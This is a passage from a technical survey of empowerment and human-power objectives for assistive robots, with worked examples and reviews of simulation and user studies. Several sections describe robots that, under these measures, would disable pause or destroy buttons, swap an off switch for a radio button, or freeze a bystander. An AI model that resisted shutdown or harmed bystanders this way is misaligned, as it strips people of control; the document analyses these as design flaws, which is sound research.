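To decide whether advice or delegation helps, a designer must define a good result. Empowerment methods instead score how much influence the person has, so adding an action to the human action space, or removing one, can change what the assistant tries to bring about.

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. They treated the link between an agent's actions and a later state of the world as a communication channel, and defined empowerment as the channel's capacity:

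E = max I(A; S′), over all ways of choosing A

A is the person's action and S′ is the later state. I(A; S′) is their mutual information, the average number of bits that seeing the later state reveals about the action. Two buttons that reliably lead to different outcomes have a capacity of 1 bit. If each button leads to the other's outcome 10 per cent of the time, the capacity falls to 0.53 bits. If both always lead to the same outcome, the capacity is zero.

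The formula takes a maximum over ways of choosing actions, so the person's real behaviour does not affect the score. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject by Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Daniel Polani, explains that the measure covers only potential influence, and that the way of choosing actions that achieves the maximum does not predict how the agent will act.

One choice among n actions carries at most log2 n bits, so T choices in a row carry at most T log2 n bits. With ten actions and three steps, the limit is about 10 bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives the same limit for a person who can react to what they see between actions. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable courses of events, or of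 distinguishable outcomes if there is only one step.

Duplicate actions therefore don't distort empowerment, unlike predictions under the Boltzmann rule. If ten ways of phrasing an objection all have the same effect, they count as one. But the designer has to decide which effects count as different. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" that selects the relevant parts of the future state. Salge and colleagues measure the channel capacity from the agent's actions to its own later perceptions, and Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use the observations an agent anticipates. Under both of these definitions, an effect that the person could never notice adds nothing to empowerment.

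Whether ignored speech counts toward empowerment depends on what the state includes. Suppose the owner of a kitchen robot can say any of eight sentences, and the robot ignores them all. If the state includes a transcript of the conversation, the owner still has 3 bits of empowerment. If it includes only the kitchen, the owner has none until the robot starts responding.

### What an off switch is worth

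Suppose the owner can bring about eight distinguishable outcomes in one step, which gives an empowerment of log2 8 = 3 bits. An off switch adds a ninth outcome and raises the total to log2 9, or about 3.17 bits. A button that turns on the radio instead would add the same 0.17 bits. If the owner can already unplug the robot, and the result looks the same as switching it off, the switch adds nothing.

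Over several steps, an off switch can add less to the owner's empowerment than a radio button if the owner acts only through the robot, every action leaves a distinguishable trace, and the robot stays off once the owner switches it off.

| Actions available | Empowerment over one step | Empowerment over three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary actions | 3 bits | 9 bits |
| Eight ordinary actions and an off switch | 3.17 bits | 9.19 bits |
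| Eight ordinary actions and a radio button | 3.17 bits | 9.51 bits |

The off switch adds less empowerment than the radio button because pressing it ends the owner's influence, while the owner can still use the other controls after pressing the radio button. By this measure, a robot that replaced the off switch with a radio button would have empowered its owner. If the designer listed a disconnected switch among the owner's actions, the calculation would overstate the owner's influence, and the robot would not detect that the switch needed repair.

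### Counting only the influence people use

Effective empowerment replaces the maximum with the person's actual behaviour. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* defines it as

expected sum over t of γ^t × I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t)

where a_t is the person's action at time t, s_t is the current state, and s⁺ is the state after a random number of further steps. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later influence count for less and sets how far ahead s⁺ tends to be.

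A rarely used safeguard scores low on this measure too. Suppose the owner chooses between "stop" and "continue", and chooses "stop" 1 per cent of the time. Even if the later state always reveals the choice, the choice carries only about 0.08 bits on average, compared with 1 bit if both options were equally likely. Choosing "stop" conveys about 6.6 bits, but 99 times in 100 the owner chooses "continue", which conveys almost nothing. If the owner stops the robot once in a thousand times, the average falls to about 0.01 bits.

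If the robot behaved so badly that the owner had to stop it 10 per cent of the time, the information from this choice would rise to 0.47 bits. The switch would then contribute more to the total score, though the total might still fall because the owner loses influence while the robot is off.

To estimate effective empowerment, the method trains the assistant to predict future states with and without knowing the person's current action. The assistant's reward is the improvement in prediction from knowing the action. The assistant must therefore be able to observe what the person does, which the paper lists as a main limitation. The paper also warns that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might exploit the measure.

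The paper proves a link between effective empowerment, E, and the average reward that people achieve, J:

√E ≤ (β / e) × J

Here β is the person's rationality parameter and e is about 2.718. For a given β, the theorem guarantees an average reward of at least (e / β)√E, so four times as much effective empowerment doubles the guaranteed reward. The theorem has four conditions:

- The person is Boltzmann-rational.
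- Every way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the states is equally likely to be what the person wants.
- Under some combination of human and robot behaviour, every state can occur.
- The measure looks sufficiently far into the future.

The condition on rewards is the hardest to accept, because it makes the position of a spoon on the worktop as likely to matter, on average, as whether dinner is cooked. The theorem also concerns an average over everything people might want, so it guarantees nothing for someone whose goal limits their later choices. The paper gives the example of a family that has fewer places to go on holiday after having a child, and notes that an assistant should not discourage the family from having one.

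### When more influence means less help

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect empowerment to a person's ability to attain goals. They introduce a quantity called goal revelation, which is how many bits an observer could learn about the person's goal by watching what happens. Their main theorem puts four quantities in order:

floor from goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information carried by actual behaviour ≤ empowerment

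The person's goal affects the world only through their actions, so goal revelation, the information events carry about the goal, cannot exceed the information the actions put into those events. Empowerment is the maximum of that second quantity over all possible behaviour, so it is at least as large as the value for the person's actual behaviour. Goal revelation also has a lower bound when no two goals can be attained together, because an observer can then guess the goal by checking which one the person attained. If there are two equally likely goals and the person attains whichever they pursue 90 per cent of the time, the observer is right at least 90 per cent of the time, so goal revelation must be at least 0.53 bits.

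A high value on the right of this chain does not imply high values to its left. In one example from the paper, a person stands in a hub with doors to four rooms and wants to enter one of them. There are also seven toggles that don't affect any goal. The person has three steps and can choose a door, flip a toggle or wait. The robot decides whether the doors or the toggles respond.

| | Toggles respond | Doors respond |
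|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable courses of events | 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 | 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 |
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Chance of entering the desired room | 0% | 100% |

With the toggles, the person has eight distinguishable options at every step, including waiting. With the doors, they can enter one of four rooms at one of three times and then stay there, or never enter. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore activates the toggles and blocks the doors. The gap in empowerment grows without limit as the number of toggles or steps increases.

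The result depends on which human actions the designer lists. If the list contained only the door actions and waiting, empowerment would be zero when the doors were blocked and 3.70 bits when they worked, so the same robot would help. Leaving out real actions would therefore improve its recommendation. A sensor that ignored the toggles would have the same effect, but the designer has to know that people don't care about the toggles to choose either the shorter list or the sensor.

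Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare scores in a single state, and note that a robot that summed scores over all the states it visits might rank its options differently. The theorem about reward does not rule out the toggle example either, because it assumes that the positions of the toggles are as likely to matter as the rooms.

Swapped controls cause another problem. Suppose the robot continues when the owner presses "stop" and stops when the owner presses "continue". If the owner keeps pressing the buttons as before, empowerment and effective empowerment both stay the same, because the result still identifies which button was pressed. The paper's example is an interface with two goals, where people can attain either one 90 per cent of the time. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits before and after the swap, but after it nobody attains the goal they are pursuing. The reward theorem excludes this case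 by assuming that people are Boltzmann-rational for the controls they have, so they would learn to press the other button. That assumption may not hold for someone who needs to stop a robot in a hurry and hasn't had the chance to learn.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the quantities in less contrived settings by simulating 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, the person had eight actions leading to five possible outcomes with random probabilities, and each outcome was a possible goal. The theorem's ordering held in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation was 0.497 bits and the lower bound from attainment was 0.274 bits.

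The state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in 57.8 per cent of environments. Goal revelation and the floor agreed on the best state in 41.8 per cent. Two random rankings of 50 states would agree on the best state only 2 per cent of the time, so these measures are clearly related. Their disagreements were also usually small. On average, the state with the highest goal revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment. Agreement across the whole ranking was lower with more actions and outcomes.

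These figures probably overstate how well empowerment works. The simulation contained no useless toggles, because every outcome was a goal, whereas a real kitchen has many controllable details that nobody cares about. It also contained no swapped buttons, because the simulated person always chose the action most likely to achieve the goal.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also propose a check that needs no list of human actions. It uses records of how often people attained the goal they were pursuing and how many goals each interaction happened to satisfy, so someone still has to record what each person wanted. With four equally common goals, a 90 per cent success rate and an average of one goal satisfied per interaction, the lower bound on goal revelation is 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. At a 25 per cent success rate, which chance would produce, the bound is zero. They recommend the check only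 for monitoring, because an assistant trained on its own measurement could corrupt it.

### Counting the goals a person could attain

Capability-based power measures attainment directly. Heitzig and Potham represent a goal as the set of states in which the person would have what they want. The person's capability for goal g in state s is

C(s, g) = 1 if g already holds in s; otherwise γ × the expected value of C(s′, g)

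where s′ is the next state and γ discounts goals that take longer. If the game ends without the goal holding, the capability is zero. The person's power combines all the goals on a list:

I(s) = log2 of the sum of C(s, g)^ζ over all goals g

The parameter ζ is greater than 1, so reliable options count for more than uncertain ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. At that value, and ignoring delay, someone who can choose either of two goals with certainty has log2 2 = 1 bit of power. Someone who has four possible goals, each with a 50 per cent chance of success if pursued, has log2(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

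The model of the person's behaviour behind these capabilities can include mistakes, habits and social norms. Empowerment includes none of these, which affects even simple recommendations, such as how many buttons to provide. A robot that maximises empowerment keeps adding buttons as long as they do different things. Heitzig and Potham's robot stops adding them when the person would press the wrong one too often. If the person chooses by the Boltzmann rule with a rationality parameter of 2, and each button achieves a different goal, the best number of buttons is about six.

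Adding an off switch to a full panel can therefore reduce measured power. With the same settings, a person with eight buttons presses the right one 51 per cent of the time and has 1.08 bits of power. With a ninth button that stops the robot, they press the right one 48 per cent of the time and have 1.05 bits. The calculation assumes that people confuse the off switch with another button as easily as they confuse any two of the other buttons. A designer could avoid the drop in power by making the switch large and red, provided that the model of the person reflected that this switch was harder to confuse with the others.

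The model also includes what the person expects the robot to do. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the approach, assumes that the person expects the worst action the robot has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham adopt this assumption to encourage the robot to make commitments, not because they think it is realistic.

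Suppose the owner might want task A or task B, and the robot has two buttons. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to obeying them, a rational owner can get either task, which gives 1 bit of power. If the robot just does A, the owner has 0 bits. If it plans to obey the buttons but does not label them, the owner has to guess, and their power is log2(2 × 0.25) = −1 bit. The robot therefore does best by labelling the buttons. Empowerment would be 1 bit with or without labels, because the two buttons have different effects even if the owner doesn't know which does what.

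### Commands, pauses and destruction

Heitzig and Potham predict that their robot will sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying. In their example, the person wants A or B, gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, and loses 1 per cent of a goal's value per step of delay. If the robot obeys at once, the person's capability for either goal is 0.89. If it asks for confirmation once and starts again whenever the answers differ, capability rises to 0.96. A second confirmation lowers it slightly, so the robot asks once. In the 2025 version, the robot asks twice because the formula does not discount the time spent on the first round of questions.

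The example assumes that nothing bad happens while the robot is asking. This is reasonable for a choice between two tasks, but not for someone shouting "stop" at a robot about to knock over a pan of hot oil. If the robot's model didn't include the oil, it might ask for confirmation then too.

Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that can enable or disable two shutdown buttons. One pauses the robot and can restart it, and the other destroys it. Enabling a button gives the person another outcome they can bring about, but pressing it takes away the robot's help. Heitzig and Potham conclude that the robot will usually enable the pause button and disable the destroy button, because destruction removes its help permanently. The robot may also disable the pause button if it predicts that people will use it often or assigns a very high value to its own help.

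Heitzig and Potham's earlier paper gives a numerical example. The person can attain 100 goals with the robot's help, and the pause button adds one more. The robot's reward in each step is −1 divided by the number of attainable goals. The person keeps the robot paused 1 per cent of the time, and can attain x + 1 goals while it is paused, including the one the button adds. The average reward is −0.01 without the button and about −(0.99/101 + 0.01/(x + 1)) with it, which is worse if x is below about 49. The robot therefore has a reason to disable the pause button if its help more than doubles the number of goals the person can attain. The paper gives a threshold of about 1 for disabling both buttons, but that does not fit a direct comparison between enabling the pause button and disabling both.

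The robot enables the destroy button in even fewer cases. In the paper's calculation, if the person would press the button in only one step in a thousand, the robot enables it only when the person could attain at least about 92 of the 100 goals without help.

In both versions, the robot assumes that people press the buttons with fixed probabilities. It therefore can't infer from a press that it is doing something wrong, which is the main reason for the robot to defer in the off-switch game. A more useful assistant also has a stronger reason to resist being stopped, since the person loses more when it stops.

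Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot could assume a small chance that it will later become corrupted and start minimising human power. A working destroy button might then be worth keeping, because it would protect people from the corrupted robot, but they do not analyse the button example under this assumption.

### Which goals are on the list

Capability-based power uses a list of possible goals instead of a guess about the person's actual goal. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this list can distort the result, for instance if it divides some goals into many more variations than others.

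Suppose a kitchen robot's list contains three goals that the owner can attain with certainty: dinner is ready, the dishes are clean, and the robot is off. Disabling the off switch lowers the owner's power from log2 3 to log2 2, a loss of 0.58 bits. If the designer splits "dinner is ready" into ten goals, one for each meal, the list has 12 goals, and disabling the switch lowers the owner's power by 0.13 bits. If the designer leaves "the robot is off" out of the list, disabling the switch does not lower the owner's power unless switching the robot off would help with another goal.

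Heitzig and Potham suggest making every state a possible goal in some models, to avoid choosing a list of goals. This would bring back the problem with the toggles. In three steps, the person can reach 64 arrangements of the seven toggles, including the starting one, but only five locations when the doors work. Ignoring delay, capability-based power would be 6 bits with the toggles and 2.32 bits with the doors, so this robot would also block the doors. Capability-based power gives the right answer in the original example because its list of goals includes the rooms and leaves out the toggles.

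Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot maximising the measure can exploit the choice of goals. They do not present any of the measures as a safe objective on its own. Heitzig and Potham recommend that the robot favour higher-scoring actions but not always take the highest-scoring one, partly because the measure may miss important aspects of power.

### The case for not guessing the goal

Defenders of empowerment methods argue that guessing what a person wants is more dangerous. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* points out that people may act against their own goals, change them or not know what they are, and that an assistant with a slightly wrong reward can do serious harm. Because empowerment methods don't infer goals, they also avoid the wrong conclusions about goals that a mistaken choice set can cause.

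Heitzig and Potham make a similar argument for capability-based power. Their robot needs data about what people in general might want, but not about the goals of the person it is helping. In their 2025 paper, they tested this in a small grid where a locked door blocked a simulated person's way. The robot counted every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without estimating where the person wanted to go.

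This is a good argument when most goals require the same help, such as unlocking a door. It is weaker when the assistant has to choose whom or what to help, because increasing one person's options can reduce a bystander's, and the assistant may give up the one option the person needs in order to add several others. The person could settle many of these cases by speaking, but if the method never forms a belief about the goal, a sentence such as "I only need the blue door" affects the assistant's choice only through its effect on later states.

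Heitzig and Potham describe two ways to combine the approaches. A robot could start with all goals weighted equally and change the weights as it learned what the person wanted, which would gradually move it towards an assistance game. Or it could infer the person's goal in the usual way but choose only from actions it did not expect to reduce people's long-term power. With the second method, a robot that was confident about the wrong goal could still disable its off switch unless losing the switch lowered measured power enough to rule that action out.

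## Simulations in which the person's options are limited or misdescribed

Formal results show that a mistaken human action space can mislead a robot, but not how much a typical mistake matters. Simulations can measure this because the researcher programs the simulated person and so knows exactly what that person wants and can do. The researcher can then change only the robot's list of human options and attribute any difference in the result to that change. A simulation can't show how often designers make the same mistakes about real people, because the researcher chooses which mistakes to test.

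### Five kinds of wrong list

In the peanut example, the robot's list wrongly included a bag the shopper had not noticed. Freedman and colleagues classify such errors by asking whether the robot's list leaves out real options, adds false ones or does both, and whether the person could choose the best option on either list. This gives five classes rather than six, because a list that only leaves out options cannot contain one the person lacks.

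The simulations tested each class in four grids of 20 by 20 squares. A route starts in the top left corner, lasts at most 35 steps, and ends early if it reaches a goal in the bottom right. Some squares contain lava. The robot knows that the goal is worth 2 units, but not how much the person minds lava or extra steps. The simulated person demonstrates the best route on their own list, and the robot interprets it as a Boltzmann-rational choice from the list it assumes the person has.

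For each class and grid, the researchers drew six random pairs of lists, for 24 runs per class. They compared each robot with one that had the correct list and called the difference in true reward "regret". Negative regret means that the wrong list happened to produce a better result.

| Class | Robot's list | Can the person choose the best option? | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
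| A1 | Leaves out real options | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 | Adds false options | Yes | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | Adds false options | No | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| B3 | Does both | No | 2.06 | 6.38 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong list often made no difference to how well the robot did. The high average for B3 comes from a few very bad runs. The worst had a regret of 24.7, which is half the total for all 24 B3 runs, and without it the average would be about 1.07. B3 can therefore produce very large losses, but 24 runs are too few to estimate its average loss precisely.

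### When errors cancel out

The results for A1 and A2 are equal in size and opposite in sign. Suppose the person has list X, the robot assumes list Y, and the error loses 0.3 units. If the person had Y and the robot assumed X, the correct and mistaken robots would swap roles, so the error would gain 0.3 units. This symmetry holds only if the person would choose the same route from either list.

Freedman and colleagues state this as a theorem. If each pair of lists is equally likely to occur in either order, and the person would make the same choice from both lists, the expected regret is zero. The same argument explains why the average for A3 is so close to zero. It doesn't apply to B2 and B3, where the person would choose a better route if they had the robot's list.

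The theorem offers little reassurance about real assistants, because designers' errors are not symmetrical. Published models leave out speech and off switches far more often than they include ones that don't exist. Errors that cancel on average can also do harm in individual cases, as in A3, where regret ranged from −1.11 to 1.17.

The robots also tended to be overconfident when their lists had too few options and underconfident when they had too many. Extra options can make a choice either more or less informative. In the earlier pan example, adding a drawer to the list made the robot more confident that the owner insisted on hooks. But adding a second, equally good hook would lower that belief from 59 to 56 per cent, because an owner who insists on hooks would now use the other hook half the time.

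### Inferring the opposite of what the person wants

The worst errors occur when the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list. In one B3 example, the person has two poor routes and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list leaves out the other poor route and includes several shorter routes with less lava, so the robot infers that the person likes both lava and long routes.

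In the corresponding B2 example, the robot's list contains poor routes and better ones. The robot now learns that the person dislikes lava, because they avoided the worse route. But it still wrongly concludes that they like long walks, because the list also contains shorter routes with the same amount of lava.

A made-up household example shows how much each error can matter. An owner who uses a wheelchair can reach only two shelves, both damp, and puts the flour on the drier one. Three higher shelves are completely dry. The robot initially thinks the owner is equally likely to dislike damp or to like it. If the low shelves have damp levels of 2 and 3, each level changes the reward by one unit, and the rationality parameter is 1, the robot reaches these beliefs:

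| Shelves the robot thinks the owner could use | Belief that the owner dislikes damp |
|---|---|
| Both low shelves (correct) | 73% |
| Only the shelf the owner used | 50% |
| Both low shelves and the three high ones | 15% |
| The shelf the owner used and the three high ones | 6% |

Leaving out the damper shelf stops the robot from learning anything. Adding the three high shelves is worse, because the robot becomes fairly confident of the opposite of the truth.

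Including all of the person's real options guarantees that the list contains something worse than their choice, but only if those options differ in quality. The peanut shopper had considered only one bag, so the robot drew the wrong conclusion even though its list included all of the shopper's real options.

### Is a longer list safer?

Freedman and colleagues tentatively recommend assuming a large choice set, because this makes A2 errors more likely and B3 errors less likely. However, the average benefit in A2 was only 0.04 units, with a standard error of about 0.10 over 24 runs, so it could easily be due to chance. The case for avoiding B3 errors is stronger, because the losses in the worst B3 runs were so large. In the shelf example, adding the missing low shelf raises belief in the correct hypothesis from 6 to 15 per cent, but also removing the three unreachable shelves raises it to 73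 per cent. A choice set containing all the options the person really has is therefore safer than one containing every option a designer can imagine.

The fifth grid shows the danger of a list that is too long. The simulated person considers only routes that end at the goal, as someone might if they took "goal" to mean "finish". The robot's list also includes a route that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. Because the person does not consider this route, they demonstrate a long one that passes through lava. The robot treats the safer route as one the person rejected, and the regret is 0.67, almost three times the B2 average. This is a single constructed case, but the person's bias is more realistic than the random lists in the main experiment.

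*Human irrationality* (2021) describes a similar error. It simulates a short-sighted person who heads for a nearby reward because a distant one is beyond the few steps they consider. A robot that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice concludes that the distant reward can't be much better. In random decision problems and a driving simulation, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality impaired the robot's inferences far more than the type of irrationality affected them when the robot knew the type.

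Giving a person too much time in the model has the same effect as giving them too many options. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), a robot infers what a simulated person called Alice wants from how she left her surroundings. If the robot assumes that Alice had time for only one or two actions, it remains uncertain about her preferences. If it assumes too much time, it correctly learns not to break a vase she left intact. But if she collected two apples and the robot thinks she had 100 steps to do it, it concludes that she doesn't care much about apples. Overestimating what a person could have done may therefore help a robot learn what to avoid but mislead it about what to help with.

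A mathematical argument also supports longer lists. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) uses Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far a model's predictions are from a person's real behaviour. This divergence is large when the person often takes actions to which the model assigns low probability. If the probabilities of actions depend on the reward in a sufficiently regular way, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the divergence.

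If the model gives zero probability to something the person sometimes does, the divergence is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. If the model instead predicts that the person will speak 10 per cent of the time and they never do, the divergence is only about 0.11. But a false option can also make the model predict poorly. In the shelf example, with all five shelves on the list, the model assigns only a 4 per cent probability to the actual choice of an owner who dislikes damp.

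Hong and colleagues also prove that, without the regularity condition, an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. Their proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, a situation they consider unlikely in practice. In their experiments with several simulated biases, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward.

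Freedman and colleagues' main experiment excludes an important type of error, in which the person's choice is missing from the robot's list. They discarded every pair of lists where this happened because they recommend a safe default for such cases. The experiment doesn't estimate the harm when an owner speaks to a robot whose model doesn't include speech, or test whether the safe default works. If the default works, a short list has an advantage because the robot detects more of its errors. The researchers tested only demonstrated routes and plan to study other kinds of feedback.

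### When the robot buries the goal

*AvE* compares goal inference with empowerment in a simulated grid. A person walks towards a goal but cannot move the heavy blocks in the way. The assistant can move a block to any adjacent open square and sees everything except the goal. The person starts in a corner behind two blocks in some trials, and in the centre with a block on each side in others.

For each condition, the researchers ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The table gives the *AvE* results, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

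| Assistant | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, every square a possible goal | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Goal inference, two possible goals, including the real one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two possible goals, real one missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Faster approximation of empowerment | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
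| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

When its list of possible goals is long or incorrect, the goal-inference assistant sometimes moves a block onto the real goal. The person walks up to the block and waits, so the assistant learns nothing more and both are stuck. The empowerment assistant avoids this because moving the block away gives the person another square to reach. *AvE* suggests that a goal-inference assistant could switch to empowerment when it gets stuck.

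*AvE* attributes the failures to the list of goals, but the person's limited actions may be just as important. Someone in a real room could point at the block or say "it's under there", but the simulated person can only walk or wait. If they could also complain, goal inference might succeed even with a long list of goals, as it already does with a short, correct one. The study varied the list but never let the person complain, so its results cannot show how much of the gap between 50 and 100 per cent would remain if they could.

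The assistant might also learn from the waiting itself. Suppose it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the goal is under the block. If a person whose goal is there always waits, and a person with an open path to another goal waits 5 per cent of the time, two waits in a row raise the assistant's belief to about 95 per cent. In a published conference review of *AvE*, a reviewer asked exactly how the goal-inference assistant updated its beliefs. *AvE* says only that the assistant used the person's action at each step, which does not explain why waiting was uninformative.

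Another reviewer noted that in both of the paper's test environments, being able to reach more states directly improves the person's chance of reaching the goal, which favours empowerment. Neither environment has anything like the useless toggles discussed earlier.

*AvE*'s success also did not carry over to harder versions of the grid. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* repeated the test with two, five, seven and ten blocks. *AvE* did well with two blocks, but on the harder versions it did worse than an assistant that acted at random, and goal inference also failed. The newer paper's method, which measures the influence people actually use, did better than both *AvE* and goal inference.

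The same paper compared the methods in Overcooked, a game in which a simulated cook and an assistant prepare meals together. These are the average scores in three kitchens:

| Kitchen | Newer empowerment method | *AvE* | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The two empowerment methods differ in which human actions they count and in how they estimate influence. *AvE* samples random actions, while the newer method learns from the simulated cook's behaviour. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* attributes its better results to an estimation method that works in more complex environments, so its higher scores are not clear evidence that it is better to count only the actions people use.

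### Simulated and real pilots

The second experiment in *AvE* used Lunar Lander, the moon-landing game mentioned earlier, in which the software copilot cannot see the landing site. The researchers trained one copilot to land successfully and another to do so while keeping the player's empowerment high. Both could see the player's last 20 inputs, which gave them some information about where the player wanted to go. To save time, the researchers approximated empowerment by simulating ten random futures and measuring how widely the lander's final positions varied.

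They first tested simulated pilots with known limitations. The figures are the percentages of successful landings with the best copilot of each type.

| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without empowerment | Copilot with empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Repeats the last input 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Chooses a wrong input 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
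| Uses only the side thrusters | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The pilot that uses only the side thrusters is the clearest example of a person with fewer options than the game allows. The empowerment copilot helped this pilot more than the other copilot did, but the pilot and empowerment copilot together still failed to land almost nine times in ten.

The researchers then recruited 20 people, who each played 50 games with each copilot. They landed successfully in 33 per cent of games with the empowerment copilot and 17 per cent with the other, a statistically significant difference. Participants also agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier. They rated it higher on average for leaving them in control, 4.7 out of 7 compared with 3.6, but this difference was not significant after a correction for the number of questions.

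Participants' comments suggested that the empowerment copilot made the lander more stable but gave them less control over the side thrusters. Giving empowerment too much weight made the copilot override the player and hover instead of landing. *AvE* shows that adding an approximation of empowerment can help human players. Players could not switch the copilot off, however, so the study does not show when they would have chosen to fly alone.

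### A bystander whose influence does not count

An assistant can also harm someone whose actions it models only as part of the environment. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, a user and a bystander move around a five-by-five grid, each trying to reach a series of goals. The researchers trained an assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective gave weight to the bystander's influence.

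The table covers four versions of the assistant, with 100 generated layouts for each. It gives the percentage of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to maximise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
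| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The paper's definition counts any fall in the bystander's empowerment, however small, so about half the layouts would count even if training were as likely to help the bystander as to harm them. Most of the figures are therefore weaker evidence of a general tendency to harm bystanders than they may seem. The clear exception is the 96 per cent figure for the goal-inference assistant that could freeze the bystander.

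This assistant repeatedly froze the bystander for three steps at a time. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with helping the user. The empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because it assumed, when calculating the user's empowerment, that the bystander would move at random. Both objectives ignored the bystander's interests, but the assistants modelled the bystander's actions differently.

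Other harms were less direct. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them sometimes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the game. In another layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not help the user. The bystander lost empowerment only relative to a random assistant, which would sometimes move the box by accident, and not relative to an assistant that did nothing.

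The choice of bystander actions also affects what the test can detect. To estimate empowerment, the researchers simulate each possible first move, let everyone move at random for the rest of three steps, and record where the bystander ends up. Because the simulation includes only physical actions, a bystander who asked the assistant to move a box would have no more measured influence than one who stayed silent.

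Yang and colleagues also tested an objective that gave the bystander's empowerment the same weight as the user's. They used 106 layouts in which an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of them and made no significant difference in the rest. This is better evidence that leaving out the bystander caused some of the harm, because the objective changed while the layouts stayed the same. But the user reached fewer goals, and the researchers had no principled way to weight each person's empowerment. The assistant also had to know what actions the bystander could take, which Yang and colleagues warn may be unrealistic when there are many bystanders.

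## Experiments with people who act outside the model

Real people can push a robot aside, steer against it, or stay silent for reasons the designer never considered. Researchers have run some experiments that changed how the machine interpreted such behaviour and others that gave people an extra way to communicate.

### Learning from a push

*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) compared a robot arm under impedance control, which returns to its planned path after a push, with one that learns from the push.

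The learning robot scores a path by adding up features along it, such as height above the table, and multiplying each total by a weight. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push and treats the bent path as the one the person wants. It then updates each weight:

new weight = old weight + α × (feature total on the bent path − feature total on the planned path)

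The learning rate, α, controls the size of the update. Suppose the weight on height is zero, the planned path has a total height of 12, and a downward push produces a path with a total of 9. If α is 0.1, the new weight is −0.3. This negative weight penalizes height, so the robot plans a lower path for the rest of the task.

Bajcsy and colleagues derive this rule from a version of Boltzmann-rational choice in which people are less likely to ask for a path far from the robot's plan, because pushing takes effort. To respond in real time, the robot keeps only its best guess about the weights and does not plan for what it might learn from future pushes. In simulations, Losey and colleagues found a negligible difference in performance between this shortcut and a more complete solution computed offline.

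Ten people with technical backgrounds attempted three tasks twice with each robot: keeping a cup upright, carrying it close to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. The researchers showed them the desired path and asked them to achieve it with as little pushing as possible.

People pushed the learning robot with less total force and for less time, and its path was closer to the desired one. The paper presents the averages in charts, but its test statistics imply that, after accounting for the attempt number, the type of robot explained about 43 per cent of the variation in effort, 39 per cent in pushing time and 16 per cent in path error. The study measured path error on the feature that needed correcting, so it doesn't give a task success rate.

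The statistical test also appears to treat all 120 attempts as independent, although they came from only ten people. The survey analysis compared each person's own scores for the two robots and still found large differences:

| Average survey score, out of 7 | Impedance control | Learning from pushes |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| The robot needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
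| The robot worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| The robot's response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

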